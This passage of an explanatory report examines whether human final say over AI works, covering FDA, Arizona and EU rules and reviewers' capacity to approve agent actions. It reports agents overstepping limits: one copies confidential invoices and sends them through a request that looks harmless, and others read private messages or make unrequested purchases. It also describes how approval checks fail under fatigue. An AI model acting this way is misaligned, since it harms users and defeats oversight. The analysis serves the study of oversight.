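| Detection | A display in which the important facts stand out, and time to look at it |
| Interpretation | Enough knowledge to see that the drug is wrong for this patient, and a realistic idea of how often the software errs |
| Capability | Permission to refuse, the skill to choose something else, and the willingness to disagree |
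| Feasibility | A way of cancelling the order that doesn't take so long that she avoids it |

The researchers tried the framework on four example cases, including automated insulin delivery, to see whether it was usable, but they did not test whether systems that meet all five preconditions cause less harm. How demanding the preconditions are also depends on what the final say is for. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three purposes: taking over when the AI fails, spotting its errors, and synergy. If the pharmacy software crashes, the doctor only has to notice and still know how to prescribe. To spot errors, she has to check orders that mostly look fine. For synergy, she also has to leave the right orders alone, which keeps r low.

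The precondition that designers most often neglect is probably the information available to the person. A doctor adds most when she knows something the software doesn't, perhaps because the patient has just told her that he stopped taking one of his tablets. She adds least when she and a more accurate AI judge the same image. In that case a hospital might get more from a second reader who doesn't see the AI's marks, since that reader's mistakes would be less likely to match the AI's.

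Hospitals can also check how well the final say works. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises radiologists to write a line every time they overrule the AI or it overrules them. After a year, he argues, the notes will show where the tool fails in their department. However, the notes can't include errors that both the radiologist and the AI missed. To find those, someone other than the radiologist has to match the scans with later diagnoses as part of their job.

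Dividing oversight between people creates a risk that each person will leave a problem for someone else to deal with. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they listed the duties of the two official overseers in an example of AI in hiring.

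## Do regulators treat human control as a safeguard, and on what evidence?

Suppose a program reads a patient's cholesterol results and lists drugs that might suit her. In the United States, the program may not count as a medical device if it shows the list to her doctor, but it does if it shows the same list to her, and its maker may then need the government's clearance before selling it. The rules differ because the doctor is expected to catch the program's mistakes.

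European law gives human control less weight. Companies can't avoid the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act just by putting a person in charge. A person's involvement can matter a great deal under data protection law, but only if it is real.

### The American exemption

In 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software qualifies if its maker intends it:

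1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern from a sensor;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline;
3. to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. to let that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

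The first condition rules out many of the tools in the trials described earlier. AI that reads mammograms, colonoscopy video or electrocardiograms is a device however much control the doctor has. The warning about steroids for a diabetic patient would probably be exempt, because the FDA's examples of exempt software include a similar automatic alert about giving certain heart drugs to people with asthma. The examples also include a tool that reports drug interactions only when a doctor types in the names of several drugs, so the exemption doesn't depend on who starts the software.

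To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers describe the software's purpose, the data it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The output should also point out anything missing from the patient's record. In two of the FDA's examples, a program ranks approved treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for patients like the doctor's own. The cancer program is exempt because the doctor can read the full studies and see which ones best match her patient, while the depression program counts as a device because she can't do this.

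Doctors need this information to check a recommendation, but providing it doesn't show that they will. The FDA says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". A maker can therefore often claim the exemption without measuring how many wrong recommendations doctors reject. The condition also concerns what the maker intends doctors to do, which may differ from what they do.

The FDA does account for automation bias in urgent decisions. It argues that people rely on software more when they have no time to consider other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition. For this reason, an alarm for stroke or sepsis counts as a medical device. A red alert from Penda's assistant about possible meningitis in a child would probably count as one too.

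The FDA's source for this is a 2004 conference paper by Cummings. In the Wharton puzzle experiments, a time limit made little difference to how often people followed wrong answers, though puzzles are a poor guide to emergencies. The assumption that people check properly when they have time is more doubtful. The doctors in the Pakistan trial weren't handling emergencies, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores. Stricter rules for urgent software still make sense, because a wrong decision about a stroke is hard to reverse.

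### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The most important change is that the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every condition except the third. The FDA still thinks such software fails the third condition, because it directs the doctor's judgment instead of supporting it.

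One of its examples is a program that assigns patients with chronic back pain to either conservative treatment or a surgeon. A professional then reviews the assignment. If the program did the same for back pain after an accident, the FDA would still regulate it as a device.

Urgency used to count under the third condition as well. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), a law firm's account of the previous version, explains that the agency considered highly automated or urgent software more likely to replace a doctor's judgment. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, confirms that urgency now counts only under the fourth condition. The change makes little practical difference, because urgent software still fails the test.

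FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revised guidance on clinical decision support software as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. The law firm Covington disagrees that it is a major deregulation, since the FDA kept many of its existing policies (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency didn't ask for public comments first, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

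The FDA's new leniency toward single recommendations weakens the doctor's control in one respect. A list of three drugs shows her that there are alternatives, but with a single recommendation she has to think of them herself. If the software wrongly presents one option as the only appropriate one, nothing on the screen will reveal the error. In its examples, the FDA has the doctor review the recommendation, but it hasn't required evidence that doctors reject a wrong recommendation as often when it appears alone as when it appears in a list.

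### Denied health claims in Arizona

Arizona regulates the insurer's doctor, not the software. Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since 1 July 2026, a health insurer can't refuse a claim as medically unnecessary until its medical director has individually reviewed the refusal. The same applies to prior authorisation, where the insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. The medical director must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

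*New Arizona law bars AI from final say in denials* (Becker's) describes the law as a ban on AI making the final decision. That is a fair account of its effect, but the law never mentions AI. An earlier House version, which the Arizona Legislature also publishes, explicitly barred insurers from using AI to deny a claim. The final wording is broader because it also stops a director from simply signing whatever a junior reviewer recommends, but weaker because an insurer can still have AI recommend every refusal.

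The law sensibly requires a doctor's review only where a mistake could deprive patients of treatment. Insurers can approve claims automatically, so patients don't have to wait for a doctor.

It is less clear how much the review will add. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of the bill, *HB 2175* (2025), a medical director already had to sign each refusal of prior authorisation and explain it in writing. The new law also requires the director to judge independently, but it sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require insurers to report how often directors disagree with the software. A director who reads the AI's recommendation, glances at the patient's file and agrees has arguably not relied "solely" on the AI, and lawyers would find it hard to show otherwise.

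### High-risk AI in the European Union

The AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are regulated products, including many medical devices, or safety components of such products. The others serve a purpose listed in an annex to the Act, such as scoring people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants or prioritising emergency patients. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains the categories in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

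For the listed uses, the Commission takes nearly the opposite approach to the American exemption. Adding a person to the process can't make a high-risk system low-risk, because the system's purpose stays the same. The system is still high-risk, and human oversight is one of the requirements it must meet.

Article 6(3) does exempt some systems that only assist. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, decides for itself whether one of four exceptions applies. The Commission gives examples of what would and wouldn't qualify:

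| Exception | Would probably qualify | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking old benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
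| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome for the applicant |

The exceptions are for systems that don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. Most decision support is meant to have that influence, so few of the tools discussed so far would be exempt if they had one of the listed uses. A system that profiles people stays high-risk whatever its task. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict her health or finances.

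Two of the exceptions apply only if a person has finished her work before the AI is used. The experiments in which people decided before seeing the AI's answer suggest that this is weak protection, since physicians in the heart-sound study abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's. The Commission partly addresses this by excluding from the exceptions systems that would reverse the person's conclusion. For systems that detect patterns, it also calls for a "meaningful and comprehensive" human review before anyone changes a decision, but it doesn't explain how a company would show that its reviews meet that standard.

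Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias by name, and overseers must be able to remain aware of it, particularly with systems that recommend decisions to people. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

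Article 14's requirements resemble the preconditions that Gaube and colleagues list for effective oversight. But awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, since training on AI wasn't enough to protect the doctors in Pakistan from that bias. Article 14 also doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch, and for most of the listed uses the provider checks its own compliance.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition cameras. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Two reviewers are a stronger safeguard than one, though both may well make the same mistake about a wrong match.

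None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now in force, postponed them. According to the European Commission, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, instead of August 2026, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, instead of August 2027. Older systems generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

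### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions the person has explicitly consented to. In those two cases, they can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

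Because of the word "solely", whether Article 22 applies depends on the person's role. If software alone rejects a loan application, Article 22 applies. If a loan officer rejects it after looking at the software's score, Article 22 seems not to apply, even if she never disagrees with the score. Wilson and colleagues expect most AI systems to fall outside the provision for this reason.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, the agency gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

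The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had reported that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges worried that applicants would otherwise have no protection, because the agency could say it hadn't decided anything and the lender usually wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

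This makes the law depend on how people actually use a score, not only on their formal power to ignore it. Of all these rules, it comes closest to testing whether the person's control works. But how often a lender follows a score doesn't show whether she is using it well, because she should nearly always follow an excellent one.

In their guidance on organisations that make decisions with their own software, the EU's data protection authorities want human involvement to be more than token, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A company could try to prove this by showing how often its staff override the software, but that could encourage staff to reject correct answers just to raise the override rate.

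### One triage score, three designs

Suppose a hospital's software reads the notes on patients arriving in the emergency department and scores how urgently each one needs a doctor. In a request-only design, a nurse asks for the score when she is unsure. In an always-shown design, a score appears beside every name. In an approval design, the software proposes each patient's place in the queue and moves the patient there once the nurse clicks to approve.

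| Rule | Request-only | Always-shown | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Device | Device | Device |
| AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| GDPR Article 22 | Could apply to patients she asks about, if she mostly just follows the score | Could apply to any patient, if she mostly just follows the score | Most likely to apply, if she approves almost everything |

The FDA treats all three the same way because the decision is urgent. Its examples include a program that uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a specialist centre, which the FDA classes as a device even though a professional receives the recommendation. The AI Act lists emergency triage as a use, and it counts scoring a patient's health from her personal data as profiling, so none of the exceptions can apply.

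Article 22 is the only one of the three under which the design could matter, and the outcome is uncertain. The SCHUFA case was about a score that one company sold to another, whereas this hospital runs its own software. A court would probably look at whether the nurse really assesses the patients. Her claim to be deciding would be weakest in the approval design, where she could clear a long queue without reading anyone's notes. Asking for a score is better evidence that she is thinking about the case, but a nurse who asked for one for every patient and copied the answers would have a similarly weak claim.

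All three rules concern what happens when the software produces an output, so they don't cover a patient whose score nobody requested. If the nurse mistakes a heart attack for indigestion and never requests a score, the software hasn't recommended or decided anything. A request-only design therefore avoids some legal exposure without making the patient safer. Arizona's law covers only insurers' refusals, so it wouldn't apply to the queue.

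### Accountability and reassurance

There are reasons for these rules besides catching errors. If a medical director has to sign a refusal, a patient, a court or a regulator can hold that person to account. The president of the Arizona Medical Association, which supported the bill, argued that refusals should be left to physicians because they can weigh each patient's needs. People may also reasonably want another person to hear them out before they lose a treatment or a loan, even if software would make fewer mistakes on average.

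Critics reply that a person's signature can reassure the public without protecting anyone. Green makes the same objection about government algorithms. Wilson and colleagues add that when the law exempts systems with a human role, companies have an incentive to exaggerate that role. They cite a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, as an example.

In the most recent complaint, an opinion article titled *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) objects that the AI Act requires a trained overseer with real authority but that "nobody says how exactly to do that or enforce it". McClune is largely right about the lack of instructions but overstates the lack of enforcement. National authorities will supervise the Act, although they can't enforce the oversight duties before December 2027.

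The critics are most persuasive about people who approve decisions in bulk before they take effect. These reviewers usually see the same file as the software, and the experiments on radiologists and physicians suggest that they will miss many of the software's errors. A person who reviews a decision after a complaint is probably better placed to catch errors, because she knows that someone disputes the decision and the applicant can tell her things the software didn't have, for example that a debt in the file belongs to someone else.

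That protection depends on people knowing that something went wrong and having time to challenge it. An applicant can dispute a loan refusal and perhaps get the loan a month later, but a patient whom triage software placed too far down the queue may not learn of the mistake until it has harmed her.

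## What happens when one request sets off many steps or many recommendations?

A doctor who asks an AI assistant whether steroids are safe for one patient gets one answer about one decision. Suppose she instead tells an agent (software that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) to renew every repeat prescription due this month. It opens 300 records, picks the doses and sends the orders to the pharmacy. She started the AI both times, but the second time she didn't choose the steps and couldn't have listed them beforehand.

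When a clinician makes one request that covers 300 patients, she loses most of the protection that having to ask gives her, because she gets the AI's choices for all of them.

One request to a coding agent can set off many steps. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. The developers' 229,000 prompts led to 2 million tool calls (such as running a command or editing a file), about nine per prompt. In the single project that *Codified Context* (2026) describes, 2,801 prompts led to 16,522 agent turns, about six per prompt.

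Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. But the longest runs, about one in a thousand, lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, compared with under 25 minutes the previous autumn.

Small risks add up over many steps. If each step independently has a chance p of doing harm, the chance that at least one of n steps does harm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that is about 9% for nine steps and 63% for a hundred.

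Steps that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so someone who sees only this last request has no reason to refuse.

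### How much time each proposal gets

If starting the AI gives a person little control over what follows, safety depends more on her final say, and using it takes time. With R reviewers who do nothing else and P proposals an hour, the number of seconds for each proposal is

t = 3,600 × R / P

| Proposals per hour | 1 reviewer | 5 reviewers | 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
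| 300 | 12 seconds | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| 3,000 | 1.2 seconds | 6 seconds | 24 seconds |

Five reviewers who share 300 proposals an hour have one minute for each. If faster software raises the output tenfold, they have six seconds, and the organisation would have to hire 45 more people to restore the full minute. Requiring two people to check every proposal halves the time again. These times are upper limits, since reviewers need breaks and proposals may arrive in bursts.

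Hossain and colleagues measured how long people take and how well they do. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The volunteers saw one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16 seconds | 55% | 92% |
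| The exact details of the action | 23 seconds | 43% | 90% |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 39 seconds | 33% | 88% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 33 seconds | 24% | 86% |

Only 20 people used each display, so the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two could be due to chance. The gap between the first and the last is much larger. People made far fewer mistakes when they had the history of the task, but they needed about twice as long to read it.

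Suppose 2% of proposals are unsafe. At 300 proposals an hour, five reviewers have time to read the best display, and if they do as well as the volunteers, about 1.5 of the 6 unsafe proposals get through. At 3,000 an hour, there are 60 unsafe proposals, and each reviewer has six seconds per decision. Even if the reviewers did as well as the volunteers who took 16 seconds, 33 would get through. The number of unsafe actions that go ahead would rise more than twentyfold when the number of proposals rises tenfold, even though the software is no less accurate.

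Careful reviewers also refuse safe requests. With the best display, people stopped 76% of the unsafe requests and 14% of the safe ones, so they would stop more safe requests than unsafe ones if fewer than about 16% of all requests were unsafe. That may still be worthwhile, because refusing a safe request might waste a few minutes, while sending the invoices would permanently breach confidentiality. But an agent would be tiresome to use if people wrongly stopped one in seven of its safe requests, which gives them a reason to stop checking.

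### What people do with approval requests

Coding agents commonly request the developer's approval before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work.

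Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous requests by paying 1,053 testers to do coding work and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, a model that reviews each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands. In August, Anthropic made this check the default for most of its individual and team subscribers, instead of asking them for permission.

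The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally would. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since its agents are more useful if they can run without interruption. The figures cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the check blocks harmless ones.

Independent surveys have found that people often approve requests without much thought. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed the code that agents wrote, so they were hardly more careful about approving actions. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). This difference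 remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more.

In a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% said they read approval requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the agent hardly saves time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, which probably make people sound more careful than they are.

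In Anthropic's February data, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the interruption rate can't show whether people step in at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% when it was about to run a risky command. Developers seem to check mainly whether they will get the program they wanted.

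In the independent *SWE-chat* logs, users interrupted only 4.5% of turns but objected to the result afterwards in about 46%, according to a language model that classified their messages. Objecting afterwards works well for code, which a developer can throw away, but it doesn't help with a deleted database or a message that has already reached a customer.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

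Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human oversight of agents gets worse with use because "oversight degrades the overseer". Nobody can list everything a flexible agent might do, so testing it before release isn't enough, and someone has to judge its actions while it runs. That person must follow a rapid stream of plans, commands and results, usually while doing her own work. She tires and starts approving out of habit. She also loses skill for lack of practice, which is Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to agents.

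They add that this could also make future models worse. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success in training, tired users will reward plans that are easy to skim, and the next model may learn to produce more of them.

The fall from 17% to 5% within a session in Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue. The evidence on lost skill is weaker. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other kinds of AI use, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and the colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill at all. They describe the training loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

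They propose ways to keep people capable of overseeing agents. For example, a user might record her own decision before seeing the agent's. An employer might plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotate staff between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI. They also propose that employers drop targets that reward fast approval.

Fatigue may explain why people miss dangerous commands, but if people stop about one in seven and software stops nearly nine in ten, improving the software looks more useful than giving people rest. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but someone would have had to be asked about every command.

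Mitchell and colleagues would also use automatic checks, but only where no judgment is needed, and they argue that better tools can't fix a reviewer's fatigue or poor understanding of the work. They could also point out that Anthropic's testers reviewed commands in an unfamiliar project. Hossain's volunteers stopped 76% of unsafe requests when they had the full history, but half of their requests were unsafe, which gave them plenty of practice. Neither experiment shows how well a rested person with good evidence does when unsafe requests are rare.

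The case for the automatic check is much stronger for routine commands, but Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Mitchell's remedies, if they work, would matter most for those changes.

### Targeting in the armed forces

Targeting support usually follows an approval design as well. Software searches sources such as drone video and intercepted signals, and marks people, vehicles or buildings as possible targets. An analyst checks whether the software identified each one correctly. A commander then decides whether to attack, considering the target's military value and the likely harm to civilians.

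Military AI decision support can vastly increase the number of possible targets even when people keep the final decision, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times. The column describes how the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, has shrunk from hours to minutes or even seconds. Human approval is only one step in that sequence, so it can take only part of that time.

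An officer who reviews targets for ten hours a day has half an hour for each if there are 20 and three minutes if there are 200. In half an hour he might watch the video or ask for a second source. In three minutes he can do little more than confirm that the software's label fits its own summary, which gives him no independent information about the target. He also can't reverse a strike, whereas a developer can discard code.

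He may also trust the software too readily. The column's examples of this automation bias come from civilian life. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road, and in a simulated emergency students followed a robot away from the fire exits. Trained officers may be more sceptical than these volunteers, but scepticism helps little if they have no time to look for other evidence.

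Public debate about these weapons has focused on whether they are fully autonomous or under human control. A weapon counts as under human control even when a commander approves a strike every few seconds, though he may be checking almost nothing. Arizona's insurance law has the same gap because it sets no minimum time for a review.

A limit on the number of targets per reviewer would address the problem more directly, though it shouldn't apply everywhere. A crew defending a ship against an incoming missile may have only seconds, so there is a case for automatic action. An attack on a building that will still be there tomorrow can usually wait for a proper review.

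### Checking an analysis by redoing it

Police face a similar problem with long documents. British forces are under pressure to use general-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, to summarise evidence and draft reports. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that having an officer check the output can't give forces both the safety and the savings they expect.

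They contrast this with older tools that do one narrow job, such as estimating the risk that someone will reoffend. An officer using one doesn't have to repeat the calculation. She combines the score with information the tool doesn't have and decides what to do. A general-purpose model takes over the analysis itself. To find a mistake in its summary of a case, she has to know what a correct summary would contain. Unless she already knows, in which case she didn't need the model, she has to do the work it was meant to save.

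Suppose an officer needs 40 minutes to read a case file and 20 minutes to write a summary. If AI writes the summary, she saves 20 minutes, but she still has to read the file to notice a threat the summary leaves out. If her force gave her only five minutes to check the draft, it would save 55 minutes, but 35 of those would come from leaving most of the file unread.

Relins and Birks go too far in calling the combination incoherent, because checking is sometimes much quicker than doing. If every sentence of a summary links to a passage in a witness statement, an officer can quickly confirm that the witness said it. But links don't reveal omissions, which may be the more dangerous errors. Relins and Birks describe a supervisor who reads an AI summary of an incident when deciding whether a vulnerable person needs protection. If the summary leaves out a threat, the supervisor can't tell from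 reading it that anything is missing.

A force could also have officers redo one case in twenty from scratch. That would show how often the summaries are wrong with a small fraction of the work of redoing every case, but it wouldn't protect the people in the other nineteen. Relins and Birks want police forces to choose narrow tools where they can, and to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have tested it on specific police tasks.

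### Approving fewer steps and limiting the agent's scope

If people can't review everything, they could review only what matters most. Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, takes this approach. As the Norwegian technology site Digi.no describes it, people approve only critical and irreversible steps, the agent works within a clearly limited area, and other agents watch it and raise the alarm if it behaves unusually.

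This could save a great deal of time. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. If that held for the 3,000 proposals an hour in the earlier example, five reviewers would see 24 an hour between them and have over 12 minutes for each.

However, the 0.8% comes from Claude's own classification of single actions, and an action can be hard to classify without its context. Copying the raw invoices into a file was reversible, and the harm came when the agent sent the file. A person who approves only the sending needs to know how the agent made the file. Similarly, the doctor can cancel a prescription order until the patient takes the drug.

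Asking people for approval less often also doesn't guarantee that they will judge better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to review every action spent about 8 seconds on each and blocked 60% of those that overreached. For another group, a model let 8 harmless actions through, and people reviewed only the other 10, which included all seven that overreached. This group blocked 54% of the seven.

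A third group set a rule in advance, "allow", "ask" or "never", for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked only about 40% of the seven actions, mainly because they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The "never" rules worked whenever people set them, because they stopped the action without asking. Yan assigned some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't perfectly random.

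That suggests an organisation should set the firm limits itself instead of leaving them to each user. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* supports this, arguing that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that its autonomy doesn't have to grow with its capability. A clinic could let an agent draft prescription renewals but never change a dose, however good it is at choosing doses.

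It could also cap how much a single request covers. If the doctor's agent had to stop after 20 patients, she would need 15 requests for her 300 renewals, and she could look at the first 20 before asking for more. None of these experiments tested such a cap, and she might press the button 15 times without checking. But if the agent had misread how her clinic records doses, she would have a chance to catch the error before it reached the other 280 patients.
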